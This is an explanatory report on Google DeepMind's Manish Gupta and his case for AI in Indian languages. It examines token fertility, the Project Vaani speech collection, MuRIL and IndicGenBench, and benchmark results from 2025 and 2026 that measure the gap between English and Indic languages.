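# Manish Gupta on Indian languages and the language gap in AI models

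## Who Manish Gupta is and what he has argued

Manish Gupta is a computer scientist and a senior director at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, where he leads research teams in India and Japan. Since 2021 he has argued in talks and interviews that AI has to work in the languages and dialects Indians speak. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, generally do better in English. India's constitution lists 22 "scheduled" languages. Gupta says the country has more than 1,500 languages in all, and counts 122 of them as major. Researchers call these and the languages of neighbouring countries Indic languages, though they belong to several families and use many scripts.

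Gupta spent the first part of his career on supercomputers. According to his Google Research profile page, *Manish Gupta*, he led the IBM team that developed the system software for Blue Gene/L, which used a very large number of slow, power-efficient processors. He later ran research centres in India for IBM and Xerox, led a video technology startup, VideoKen, and became director of Google Research India before taking his present post. He told the computing society ACM (2021) that many experts had expected Blue Gene to fail, and he concluded that researchers should attempt something that looks impossible at least once in their lives. He made much the same argument about Indian AI models in 2025.

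### Why a model can be good in English and poor in Santali

A language model learns from a corpus, a collection of text or recorded speech. During training, it predicts the next token, a piece of text that is often part of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token a little more likely. The model's ability in a language comes from a huge number of these small adjustments, or carries over from other languages. English makes up a large share of the text on the web, so it gets most of the adjustments.

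Santali is a scheduled language of eastern India with more than seven million speakers, but they have put little text online. That makes it a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it. A zero-corpus language has no digital corpus at all. Training on a lot of Hindi gives a model a head start in Marathi, which shares Hindi's script and a good deal of its vocabulary, but helps little with Santali, which comes from a different language family and has its own script, Ol Chiki.

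Tokenization adds a second disadvantage. Developers usually build a model's set of tokens from the most frequent character sequences in its training text, so common English words get a token each, while a Santali word may be split into single letters or even smaller pieces. Token fertility is the average number of tokens a model uses per word. To use invented figures, a hundred-word question takes 130 tokens at a fertility of 1.3 and 800 at a fertility of 8. Companies commonly charge developers by the token, and a model can read only a limited number at once, so the same question costs more at a higher fertility, takes longer to process and leaves less room for other text.

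Even in Hindi, people often type sentences quite unlike those on a news site. "Kal meeting hai kya?" ("Is there a meeting tomorrow?") has an English noun in a Hindi sentence, which linguists call code-mixing, and the Hindi is written in Latin letters, which is transliteration. There is no fixed spelling, so "no" may be written as "nahin" or "nahi".

The language gap is the difference between a model's performance in English and in another language on the same task. Researchers measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A language without a benchmark can have a wide gap that nobody has measured.

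### What he has said, 2021–2026

Gupta had already made most of his argument in the ACM interview of 9 September 2021. He said that only about 11% of people in India speak English, and that his teams wanted to give every person access to information in their native language. He named two obstacles: most Indian languages have few web resources, and people mix languages, vary their spelling and pronounce English words in ways that existing models handle poorly. He pointed to MuRIL, a Google model for 16 Indian languages and English, as a start.

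He credited that work to teams under Partha Talukdar and Aravindan Raghuveer. He speaks about language research as the person who runs the teams, though press coverage makes it easy to mistake his laboratory's research for his own. He is not an author of the MuRIL paper or of the paper on IndicGenBench, a later benchmark for Indic languages, whose team thanks him for support and guidance. Yet Accel's podcast page, *Google DeepMind's Manish Gupta on Opportunities for AI Startups in India*, features IndicGenBench as a highlight of his interview. He is also easy to confuse with Nitish Gupta (2024), a research scientist at the same laboratory who presented IndicGenBench and the speech collection Project Vaani in a talk at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur. Manish Gupta's own papers, which number about 75, include work on parallel computing and compilers.

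In June 2023, Google had just opened its language model PaLM to Indian developers at an event in Bengaluru. In *'Google is studying AI bias in Indian context'*, an interview for the newspaper Mint, Das (2023) asked Gupta whether the company would support these developers' projects. He answered that startups could now build on Google's programming interfaces, with help from its engineering and cloud teams. The interview also covered the quality of Indian-language data, researchers' access to computing power, and how bias differs between India and the West.

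At the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai in August 2024, Gupta talked mostly about data. Businessworld reported him saying that 73 of the 125 languages in Google's Project Morni had no digital corpus. The report is undated, but Project Vaani's *Media Coverage* lists an article on Morni from 30 August. That November, at the Google Cloud Startup Summit in Bengaluru, he spoke again about access. According to Businessworld, he said that a farmer's daughter and a neighbour's son in Assam should be able to get information in their native language. He also asked for more investment in AI research in India, and urged founders to work with researchers and deploy AI responsibly.

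In 2025 he spoke at Ideas of India, a conference of the broadcaster ABP, in a session titled "Transforming India with AI: Why We Need More Data". Digital Terminal's *Google DeepMind’s Dr. Manish Gupta Calls for India’s Leadership in AI Innovation* (2025) consists almost entirely of quotations from the session, including that AI must benefit "everyone, not just the privileged few". At Google's Gemini Day he said that Gemini worked in nine Indian languages and that his colleagues were preparing it to understand over a hundred, as Outlook Business' *Gemini Being Trained to Understand Over 100 Indian Languages* reported. He also called it the best model for the roughly 29 that Google had benchmarked. His recorded interview of 29 April with Asoodani (2025), in *Inside Google DeepMind’s Mission Beyond DeepSeek*, focused on adoption: nearly 30% of users had taken up tools like Gemini, and the aim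 was to reach the rest. On 23 July, at the developer event I/O Connect India, he announced a collaboration with BharatGen, an Indian model-building project.

That December he told the PTI news agency that people could now interact with AI models through voice, cameras and video as well as text (The Week, *AI most powerful force for progress boosts scientific discovery capabilities*, 2025). For people who read little, speech may matter more than any gain in written Hindi. A day later, *Google brings Indic language AI to agriculture and healthcare* (Das, 2025) reported Gupta's view that farming and health tools need command of Indic languages because they have to interpret conditions that vary by region.

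His remarks from 2026 are about tools for developers. When Google released Gemma 4, part of its family of open models that anyone can download and adapt, he said that it and two other releases would let developers with any budget "solve uniquely local problems", according to Infinity Compliance's *Neural Dispatch*. In July 2026, The Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils New AI Programmes, Tools for India Ecosystem* reported that Gemini Live, the spoken version of Gemini, supported 25 Indian languages and dialects, including Bhojpuri and Maithili.

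### Four claims and what would test them

Over five years the argument has changed little, and it comes down to four claims. They need quite different kinds of evidence.

The view that people should get information in their own language is partly a value judgement, which no experiment can refute. But it also rests on the factual premise that language keeps many people from information they would otherwise use. The 11% figure supports this premise, as does a figure from Mitesh Khapra, who heads AI4Bharat, a research laboratory at IIT Madras. In a talk that Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre's *Towards transforming the Indian language technology ecosystem* summarises, Khapra drew on the 2011 census to say that two Indians picked at random have only a 36% chance of being able to talk to each other. So Hindi does not reach everyone who lacks English. A direct test would give comparable groups the same information,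 one in its own language and the other in whatever language it now has to use, and compare how many people in each understand it and act on it. Surveys of AI use are weaker evidence. One by the research firm Kantar with Google, which Outlook Business reported from Gemini Day, found that 61% of Indians had never used AI and that 75% found it complex. But it covered 8,000 people in 18 cities, which leaves out villages, and people may find AI complex for reasons other than language.

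Gupta's second claim is that missing data is the main obstacle. *Our Languages, Our Data*, an article in the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) magazine Kernel, likewise describes data as the limiting factor for speech technology, and Khapra blames the poor state of Indian language technology on the lack of data and of open access to it. Counts of text and recordings can establish that data is missing, but testing whether this is the main problem requires training the same model with and without extra data in a language, then comparing the gain with that from a better set of tokens or a larger model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, lists talent and research beside data as India's urgent gaps, but it is asking whether India can lead in AI rather than why a given model does badly in Santali.

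His least directly argued claim is that translating English answers is not enough. It follows from his remarks on code-mixing in 2021 and on regional context in 2025, but at the 2024 startup summit he also discussed the growth of Google Translate, which by then supported 28 Indian languages. His colleague James Manyika (2026), in *AI for everyone in every language*, is blunter, describing the company's move "beyond traditional text translation". Researchers can test the claim by comparing a system that answers directly in, say, Marathi with one that translates the same questions into English, answers them and translates the answers back. The result depends heavily on where the questions come from. Khapra objected that earlier benchmarks for Indian languages consisted of sentences translated from English, and such a test favours the translating system because every question began as clear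 English.

Farming shows what Gupta means by local context. Many Indian farmers measure land in bighas, and the size of a bigha differs from state to state, so a model can translate the word correctly and still recommend the wrong amount of fertiliser. One could test whether such context matters by giving farmers or health workers the same tool with and without local knowledge, having agronomists or doctors grade the advice, and then following harvests or patients. Download figures would not settle the question, and neither would grants, which show only Google's conviction. Google's philanthropic arm has given the nonprofit Wadhwani AI $2 million for a farming model in Indian languages and $2.5 million to pilot an assistant for community health workers, according to Google's *Powering India's AI Progress* (2025).

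### Whose models

At Ideas of India, Gupta also said that India "is not a poor country anymore" and should develop its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. In reply to those who think this takes hundreds of millions of dollars, he called for courage and cited the transformer, the network design that made ChatGPT possible. Google researchers trained the first transformers in 2017 in days on a single machine with eight processors, so a good idea can be cheap, but the models that made the design famous cost vastly more.

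About five months later, Gupta said Google would work with BharatGen, which is based at IIT Bombay, on Indic language models, speech recognition and text-to-speech (PTI report in The Week, *Google to collaborate with IIT Bombay’s BharatGen*, 2025). He added that Sarvam, Soket AI and Gnani, three startups selected by the government's India AI Mission, were building their next models on Gemma.

A model built on Gemma is not obviously India's own. Starting from Gemma saves most of the cost of training, and the new model keeps much of what Gemma learned from English. But the Indian developer also inherits Google's choice of tokens and training data, and depends on Google for the next version. These limits may be acceptable if the aim is to provide good service in Marathi or Santali soon, but an adapted Gemma only partly achieves independence. Gupta does not say in his reported remarks which aim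 he has in mind.

AI4Bharat takes another approach, with a stated mission to bring Indian languages level with English through open datasets, models and applications that others can inspect and reuse. Khapra has estimated that one million sentences in each of the 22 scheduled languages would cost 990 million rupees, or roughly $12 million, at 15 words a sentence and 3 rupees a word. A government or Google could easily afford that, but it is a lot for a university laboratory. His team therefore used the method that had worked for English, collecting large amounts of noisy text from the web and adding a small amount of clean, hand-made data.

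The state has its own programme, Bhashini. In Google (2022), the director of IISc described it as India's national language mission and as the channel through which Project Vaani releases its recordings, so the public and corporate efforts overlap. Manyika himself argued at a panel in February 2026 that wider access requires public digital infrastructure, and gave Bhashini as one example, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *AI for Social Good Using Technology to Create Real-World Impact* (2026). The two routes differ mainly in control of the finished model, meaning whether a public body or university can examine it, change it and keep it running if a company loses interest.

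Google, Gupta's employer, has a large stake in how well AI models handle Indian languages. In October 2025 it announced a $15 billion investment in India, including a very large data centre in Andhra Pradesh. It has also offered Indian students a free year of its paid AI plan and is putting $2 million into a new research hub for Indic language technology at IIT Bombay. Accounts of its smaller grants differ. PTI listed BharatGen among three recipients of $50,000 for Indic language models, but Google's own announcement names IIT Bombay and says the money is for a database of diseases and genetic conditions in the Indian population.

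This does not make Gupta wrong, and Khapra, who builds open alternatives to models like Google's, agrees with him about access and data. The commercial interest matters most when Gupta praises Gemini or recommends Gemma as the base for Indian models, since Google would benefit directly if developers took his advice.

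## How much data India's languages have, and what Project Vaani adds

In August 2024, Gupta said that 73 of Google's 125 target languages had no digital corpus. He also said, according to BusinessWorld, that nearly 10% of the world's population speaks Hindi, but that it made up just 0.1% of the text on the internet. If text were in proportion to speakers, there would be about a hundred times as much Hindi online. BusinessWorld gives no source for the language count or Hindi's share of online text, and both depend on definitions. A linguist might call a Bible translation or an hour of recorded folk songs a corpus, though neither would be much use for training a model. Hindi's share of the internet also depends on whether one counts websites, pages or words.

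Wikipedia article counts are easier to check. The IndicGenBench paper lists 6.6 million articles in English and 160,000 in Hindi, a ratio of about 41 to 1. Articles vary widely in length, so the counts are only a rough guide to how much Hindi text a model could learn from.

The number of languages is also uncertain. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials in the 2011 census sorted people's own answers into 1,369 mother tongues, then grouped those with more than 10,000 speakers into 121 languages. Gupta's figures of 122 major languages and "more than 1,500" in all match the 2001 census better. The 22 scheduled languages are a political list, and parliament added Santali to it only in 2003.

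The number of languages counted depends heavily on how they are grouped. The census treats Garhwali, spoken in the Himalayan foothills, as a form of Hindi, while some linguists consider it a separate language (Dhasmana, Srivastava and Chiang, 2026, *Dialect Matters*). Google seems to have divided languages more finely than the census did. Gupta said each of Google's 125 languages had more than 100,000 speakers, yet the census found only 121 with more than 10,000.

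### Project Morni

Google wanted a single model to cover all 125 languages. In December 2022 it announced that it had started work on one for over 100 Indian languages, in both speech and text. By 2024 the project was called Morni, short for Multimodal Representation for India.

It is not clear what became of Morni. Google does not mention it in either of two posts on its Indian language work, *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI* (2025) and *Deepening our commitment to India’s AI ambition* (2026). The goal may have passed to Gemini, which Gupta's colleagues were preparing for over a hundred Indian languages in 2025, but Google does not make that connection in either post.

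### How Vaani collects speech

The Indian Institute of Science runs Project Vaani with ARTPARK, its technology park for AI and robotics, and Google funds it. Several Google DeepMind researchers, including Partha Talukdar, co-authored the project's main paper. The plan is to record over 150,000 hours of speech from about a million people across all 773 districts of India.

Vaani collects speech district by district, because its organisers think of Indian speech as changing gradually from place to place. Most earlier collections started from a list of languages, usually scheduled ones. Vaani's organisers chose the first districts to cover as many of the census languages as possible, and aim for about 200 hours of speech from each district.

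Local coordinators look for at least 800 speakers per district, aged 20 to 70 and balanced between men and women, and use identity documents to check that they are natives of the area. A phone app shows each speaker a series of photographs, some taken in the district and some common to many districts. The speaker describes each one aloud for 10 to 20 seconds in the language they use at home. Describing photographs works for people who cannot read and for languages that have no script, and it produces more natural speech than reading sentences from a screen. Nobody may contribute more than 15 minutes, so it takes at least 800 people to fill the 200 hours.

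The project's leader, Prasanta Kumar Ghosh, told Kernel that speakers "give us the name of their languages, and we record it as such." Transcribers from the same district then write out 5–10% of the recordings, and software and local listeners check the results.

Each speaker signs a consent form that transfers ownership of the recordings and permits their release without restrictions. The project's licence lets anyone use the data, including for profit, as long as they credit the source. Small startups that could never afford to collect their own recordings therefore get the same ones as Google. The speakers gain only if somebody builds something useful in their language, and they have little say in what gets built after they sign.

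Three contractors do the fieldwork. The project pays for a batch in full if less than 3% of its audio breaks the rules, and rejects it if more than 10% does. These terms don't set a pay rate for the speakers. *Vaani (IISc / ARTPARK)*, on the government's data portal AIKosh, calls them "volunteers".

Accounts of where to find the data conflict. Google promised in 2022 to release it through Bhashini, and said in 2025 that it was available both there and on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. But Project Vaani's home page, *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India*, still says the project hopes to release the data through Bhashini and describes Hugging Face as the only outlet. The government portal AIKosh also has a copy, listed as *VAANI*, but the listing describes an older version with about 21,500 hours. The listing showed 218 downloads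 in November 2026.

### 31,278 hours, almost half of them Hindi

The first phase produced over 14,000 hours of audio in 58 languages from 80,000 speakers in 80 districts, or about ten and a half minutes per speaker. By November 2026 the home page listed 31,278 hours, 156,208 speakers and 165 districts. That is about a fifth of the districts and a fifth of the 150,000-hour target, which Dhasmana and colleagues mistakenly describe as already collected. Transcription is further behind, with 2,122 hours done, just under 7% of the audio. The plan in Hugging Face's *HuggingFace, IISc partner to supercharge model building on India's diverse languages* was for 15,000 hours.

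In July 2026 Google reported data for "109 Indic languages", whereas the home page gives 105. The main paper's list of 109 counts three languages twice, as Dogri and "Dogari", Liangmai and "Liangmei", and Manipuri and Meitei. It also includes "Bihari", a loose term for several languages of Bihar. Without these four extra entries the total is 105, which matches the paper's table of hours and includes English.

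Even so, Vaani is far broader than earlier datasets. According to Hugging Face's article about it, *When Speech AI Meets the Long Tail of Languages* (2026), 59 of its languages are missing from other open speech collections and eight from the 2011 census. IndicVoices, a large speech dataset with 19,550 hours, covers 22 languages.

For many of these languages, though, Vaani has little data. Hindi accounts for 14,868 hours in the paper's table, or 48% of the total, and the top five languages together account for 73%. Of the 105 languages, 57 have less than ten hours each, and 26 of those have less than one, including Kuki, which has about two minutes.

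The hours also don't follow the number of speakers. Santali has more than seven million speakers but only seven hours, while Garo, a language of Meghalaya with about a million speakers, has 471 because the project recorded in three districts where people speak it. Sampling by district has this weakness because a language can have many speakers nationally and still be a minority language almost everywhere the team goes. The government's Adi Vaani, an unrelated project for tribal languages that started with Santali and three others, instead aims for 100 hours of speech in each language (IANS's *AI-powered 'Adi Vaani' bridging digital divide for tribal communities* (2026)).

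The amount of Hindi recorded in some states is also surprising. In Goa, whose official language is Konkani, the project has 97 hours of Hindi and 66 of Konkani. In Arunachal Pradesh, where people from different communities use Hindi to talk to each other, it has 476 hours of Hindi and only four of Nyishi, the language of the state's largest community. Many of these speakers may use Hindi at home, but some may have switched to it because they were talking into an app for a stranger. If so, the collection understates how much people speak the smaller languages it was meant to find.

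Vaani was also meant to have an even spread of ages, but 61% of its speakers are between 20 and 30 and fewer than 4% are over 60. About 72% finished school or have a degree. Gupta's case for voice technology is strongest for people who read little, and Vaani has relatively few of them.

### Do the recordings make better models?

To answer this, researchers have to train or test a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text, and compare its output with a human transcript. They cannot answer it by counting hours. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the transcript. Two wrong words and one missing word in a ten-word sentence give a rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if the program adds a lot of words.

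Spelling complicates the comparison. For *Vaani Benchmark V1.0*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) had three people independently transcribe each of 5,050 Hindi clips. Even after the researchers removed punctuation and annotations, all three versions matched for only about a quarter of the clips. They then tested ten speech recognisers. Against a single transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error rate, 19.0%, and OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 the highest, 32.8%. When the researchers accepted a word that matched any of the three transcripts, the rates fell to 12.3% and 26.4%, so about a third of Gemini's apparent errors were legitimate variants. Scored the same way against the other two, each human transcript had an error rate of 6.6%, just over half of Gemini's.

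Code-mixing hurt some programs far more than others. The Hindi recogniser Shrutam substituted a wrong word for 12.8% of Hindi words and 28.3% of English ones, while the rates for Google's Chirp 3 were 10.2% and 12.8%.

These results show how hard Vaani's speech is for existing systems, but not whether training on it helps. The project's main paper reports a test of that. Researchers further trained a small version of Whisper on Vaani recordings in Hindi, Bengali, Kannada and Telugu, one language at a time, using 69 to 331 hours for each. The error rate fell in all four languages, including on test sets collected by other groups. This is good evidence that more data improves a model, though a larger model or a better set of tokens might have reduced errors more.

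*SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt so far, a speech recogniser for 65 languages trained in three stages. In the first, using only Vaani's audio, the team hid short stretches of sound and trained the model to pick out the right one from among 50 wrong ones. In the second, the model learned to match spoken descriptions with the photographs that had prompted them. Neither stage needs transcripts, so both could use the 93% of Vaani that is untranscribed. The model learned to produce text only in the last stage, from about 31,000 hours of transcribed speech in 24 public collections, of which Vaani supplied a small part.

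On 17 languages that other systems also support, SraVaani's average error rate was 28.4%, against 30.2% for AI4Bharat's IndicConformer, 33.9% for Sarvam's Saaras v3 and 39.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It was no better than IndicConformer in Hindi, but much better than all three in Maithili and Nepali. Its error rate in Santali was still high, at 57.3%, even though the training data included more than 100 hours of the language, mostly from other collections. The Santali figure comes from only seven minutes of test speech.

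The researchers also tested 32 languages that none of the rivals officially supports. The median error rate was about 51%, which is too high for most practical uses, but rates varied very widely. Some of the results appear below beside the amount of transcribed speech in Vaani.

| Language | Transcribed speech in Vaani (hours) | SraVaani's word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chakma | 50.3 | 51.2% |
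| Garo | 47.3 | 9.5% |
| Mizo | 20.8 | 25.3% |
| Kokborok | 4.6 | 68.2% |
| Kumaoni | 1.7 | 30.4% |
| Awadhi | 0.3 | 43.8% |
| Nyishi | 0.1 | 93.9% |

Garo and Kokborok belong to the same branch of the Tibeto-Burman family. Garo has ten times as much transcribed speech as Kokborok and about a seventh of the error rate, as one would expect if Gupta is right about data. Kumaoni and Awadhi do fairly well with almost no transcribed speech of their own, probably because they are close to Hindi. Chakma fits neither pattern, with slightly more transcribed speech than Garo but five times the error rate. Unsettled spelling may be part of the reason. When Dhasmana and colleagues tested a Hindi recogniser on related languages, its error rate tended to be higher where more of the words in the transcripts occurred only once, which they take as a sign of inconsistent spelling.

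All the scores in the table probably make SraVaani look better than it is, because it was trained on recordings that the same project made in the same way as the test clips. Pulikodan and colleagues acknowledge that independent test data could lead to different conclusions. They also report no results for a version trained without Vaani, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over other systems comes from Vaani's recordings.

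Dhasmana and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame, who are not part of Project Vaani, tested IndicWav2Vec, a Hindi speech recogniser trained on clean speech from YouTube and the radio. Its error rate on Vaani's Hindi was 50.4%. Several models they trained on Vaani's Garhwali had error rates of at least 49.3%.

They also found that the kind of data can matter more than the amount. A model trained on 102 hours of Hindi and two related dialects had an error rate of 93% on Haryanvi, a dialect it had never heard. When trained on only the 1.7 hours of dialect in that data, it had an error rate of 51%. However, the first model's training run may have gone wrong, because it produced more wrong characters than there were characters in the transcript. In a similar test on Jaipuri, a dialect of Rajasthani, 7 hours of dialect did about as well as 17 hours that included standard Rajasthani (30.1%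 against 30.9%). Across all their tests, models trained on dialects did better on other dialects, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. If this pattern holds, a few hours of speech from a new district may help its speakers more than another thousand hours of standard Hindi.

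## What controlled tests show: MuRIL, IndicGenBench and later evaluations

A language model, unlike a speech recogniser, has to understand text and usually write a reply. Google's researchers in India worked on understanding in 2021 with MuRIL, the model Gupta pointed to in his ACM interview, and tested both understanding and writing in 2024 with IndicGenBench.

### MuRIL

Multilingual models of the time often covered a hundred or more languages, so Indian languages made up a small share of their training text and tokens. Khanuja, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *MuRIL*, trained a model on only 16 Indian languages, not including Santali, and English. The model has 236 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which makes it tiny by current standards. MuRIL is an encoder, so it can't hold a conversation. It converts text into numbers that another program can use, for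 instance, to find the names in an article or tell a positive review from a negative one.

The researchers trained MuRIL on two tasks. In masked language modelling, the model predicts hidden tokens in a passage from the rest of the text. In translation language modelling, it does the same with two versions of the passage side by side, and can use one to fill the gaps in the other. The second version was either an English translation or the same text in Latin letters. Software produced most of these pairs. Google's translation system translated web pages and Wikipedia articles, and a program called indic-trans transliterated Wikipedia.

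Some languages had far less text than others, so the researchers repeated their Wikipedia articles. The number of repetitions for language i came from this formula:

m_i = (n_max / n_i)^(1−α)

Here n_i is the number of tokens in language i, n_max is the number in the largest language, and the researchers set α to 0.3. A language with a hundredth as much text as the largest gets a multiplier of 100^0.7, or about 25, which cuts the ratio between the two from 100:1 to about 4:1. An α of 1 would change nothing, and an α of 0 would give every language the same amount of text. Repeating text is easy, but it adds no new words or facts and cannot help a language that has no corpus.

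The team then built MuRIL's vocabulary of 197,285 tokens from the rebalanced text. Storing it takes roughly 150 million of the model's 236 million parameters, but it lets MuRIL split Indian words into fewer pieces than multilingual BERT, the older Google model used for comparison.

For most of the tests, Khanuja and colleagues trained multilingual BERT and MuRIL further on labelled English examples, then tested them in Indian languages. Across seven tasks, multilingual BERT averaged 59.1 and MuRIL 68.6. For four of the tasks, the researchers also transliterated the test text into Latin letters. Multilingual BERT's average on those four fell by more than half, from 53.6 in the original scripts to 21.1, while MuRIL's fell by less than a quarter, from 63.0 to 48.9.

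The transliteration result probably overstates MuRIL's ability. The researchers used indic-trans to make the test text and much of the training text, so MuRIL was trained on that program's spellings, and people typing Hindi on a phone don't follow its spelling rules.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because MuRIL differs from multilingual BERT in its training text, vocabulary, paired passages and rebalancing. Khanuja and colleagues credit the vocabulary with a significant part of the gain, but they did not train a version that changed only the vocabulary, and they compared MuRIL only with multilingual BERT. The experiment is good evidence that a model built for Indian languages can beat a general one of its time, but it doesn't settle Gupta's claim that missing data is the main obstacle.

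### IndicGenBench

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *INDICGENBENCH*, tested models that write. (This Gupta is Nitish, not Manish.) Their benchmark covers 29 languages in 13 scripts and has five tasks:

- summarising an English news article in the target language
- translating sentences from English and into English
- answering a question about a passage in the same language
- answering a question about an English passage in the language of the question
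- answering the same kind of question in English

Nearly all the material came from existing tests. Professionals translated English items into each language that lacked them, and were paid between $2.80 an hour (Pashto) and $15.90 an hour (Tibetan). Translation gives every language the same items, so a lower score in Konkani than in Hindi can't be due to harder questions. It also avoids having to write new items from clean text, which many of the smaller languages lack.

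PaLM-2-L, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2, did best on most tasks. Its summaries averaged 21.2 out of 100 in Indian languages and 41.1 in English, on a measure of how many short runs of letters they share with human-written summaries. In reading comprehension, it scored 69.3 in Indian languages and 83.7 in English. This gap probably understates the problem, because the reading task covers only 12 of the better-resourced languages.

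When answering in English about an English passage, GPT-4 scored lower on questions in English (37.9) than on questions in Indian languages (46.0). This is probably because the score depends on words shared with a very short reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply loses marks.

Singh and colleagues sorted the languages into three groups by how much text they have on the web. When PaLM-2-L translated from English, it scored 56.9 for the higher-resource languages and 41.9 for the low-resource ones. The gap was smaller when it translated into English, with scores of 68.2 and 62.6. The researchers conclude that models understand these languages better than they write them. A model may therefore understand a question in Bodo but make mistakes in Bodo when it answers.

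Some of the difference may come from how translations are scored. Every translation into English is compared with the same English reference text, whereas a translation into a language without settled spelling can lose marks for a legitimate variant. But native speakers also found real faults when they read 20 summaries and 20 translations in each of five languages: Awadhi, Haryanvi, Chhattisgarhi, Konkani and Assamese. In the first three, which are close to Hindi and share its script, PaLM-2-L mixed in Hindi words and got verb endings wrong. Some summaries contained information that was not in the article, and some translations left out something important or used the wrong sense of an English word.

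### Tokens and the length of a prompt

Token fertility ranged from 4.1 tokens per word for Pashto to 19.9 for Tibetan. At those rates, the 1,920-token prompt that Singh and colleagues used as an illustration holds about 470 words of Pashto or 96 of Tibetan. They measured fertility with OpenAI's tokenizer because Google had not released PaLM 2's, so the figures can't directly explain PaLM-2-L's scores.

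A short prompt leaves less room for worked examples, but most of the benefit comes from the first one. PaLM-2-L's average score for translating into Indian languages was 31.1 with no example, 47.5 with one and 49.3 with five. When no example is available in the right language, one in a related language is a decent substitute. In low-resource languages, PaLM-2-L scored 26.2 on questions about English passages when given an English example, 41.5 with a Hindi one and 53.9 with one in the language being tested.

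Newer tokenizers have made this disadvantage small for some languages. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat (2026) used the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4 to count the tokens in English documents and their translations. Bengali needed about 1.2 times as many tokens as English, Odia 2.9 times, and Manipuri in its own script, Meitei Mayek, 7.6 times.

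### Was Gemini the best "bar none"?

In April 2025 Gupta said that Gemini was the best model, "bar none", in around 29 Indian languages. According to Outlook Business, he based this on "our benchmarks". He probably meant IndicGenBench, which covers 29 Indian languages and which his own laboratory built.

The best outside check came that December. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) contains 13,207 multiple-choice questions from the national exam for Indian university teachers and PhD applicants, in 11 languages, ten of which are also in IndicGenBench. Of the 20 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 58%, followed by GPT-5 with 45% and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 43%. Guessing would give about 25%. Gemini led in all 11 languages, even though Flash is a smaller version of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 was an OpenAI flagship released after Gupta spoke.

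This result calls for caution, partly because the test included only the lighter models from Anthropic and xAI. The exam papers and their answers had also been on an official website for years, so they may have been in any of the models' training data. *IndicParam* also has ties to BharatGen, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns against treating it as purely independent. This matters less for Gemini's ranking, since Maheshwari and colleagues tested no BharatGen model, although BharatGen is also a Google partner. On balance the result supports Gupta for 2025, at least in the languages it covers, though even the best model got more than four in ten questions wrong.

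Gemini scored 55.7% in Marathi and 54.2% in Dogri, although a large collection of web text holds 1.5 billion words of Marathi and only 0.6 million of Dogri. This comparison shows little about how scores depend on data, because each language had its own exam, mostly on its own literature and linguistics, and the Dogri exam may have been easier.

For OpenAI's IndQA benchmark, described in *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions on subjects such as food, law and literature in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish. GPT-5 scored below 40%, according to the website Parameter, but OpenAI had kept only questions that most of its own strongest models failed. This selection lowers the scores of all OpenAI models and gives other companies' models an unfair advantage, so IndQA scores don't show which company's model is best either.

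### The gap in 2026

*IndicDBBench* (2026) measures the language gap in turning plain questions into database queries. On a sample of 500 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 50.8% right in English and an average of 44.3% in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, a gap of 6.5 points. The gap was 6.1 points for GPT-5.4 Mini, 7.0 for Sarvam 105B, which its Indian developer trained for Indian languages, and 18.6 for Google's older Gemma 3 27B. Three of the four models had a smaller gap in Hinglish than their average across the five languages, which is encouraging for the code-mixing that Gupta has talked about since 2021.

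NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested ten models that anyone can download. On MILU 1.5, a set of Indian exam questions, all ten did better in English than in Indian languages on average, though the strongest had narrowed the gap considerably. NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3.5 Super had the highest overall score, 90.1%, and Gemma 4 31B scored 87.6%. The size of the gap also depends on the task. The strongest models' mathematics scores varied by at most about three points across 12 Indian languages. The leading models' scores for following precise instructions, such as a word limit, varied by 8.5 to 11.6 points.

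These results help Gupta's case for building on Gemma. Gemma 4 31B was one of the three strongest models overall in NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's tests. It also came first in *VakyArth* (2026), a test of implied meaning, and beat the similar-sized Sarvam 30B in every Indian language in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of facts about India. However, on one of the translation tests, the larger Sarvam 105B scored 81.5 for translating into Indian languages, while Gemma scored 58.7.

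Results are much worse in small languages. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat reused IndicGenBench's sentences to compare programs that translate from English. The scores below again measure overlap with a human translation, but the formula differs slightly from the 2024 one, so they can't be compared with PaLM-2-L's scores.

| Program | Hindi | Maithili | Bodo | Santali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans2 (1 billion parameters) | 58.1 | 49.4 | 44.0 | 27.8 |
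| Sarvam-Translate (4 billion) | 57.3 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 55.5 | 43.1 | 19.5 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 52.1 | 32.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

All four models are competent in Hindi. In Bodo, Gemma scores less than half as much as IndicTrans2, a specialised translator from AI4Bharat that is about a thirtieth of Gemma's size, and Alibaba's Qwen produces almost nothing usable. When set to always choose the most likely next token, Gemma also got stuck repeating itself in Bodo and Santali. A good Hindi score or strong general ability therefore doesn't show that a model can handle these languages.

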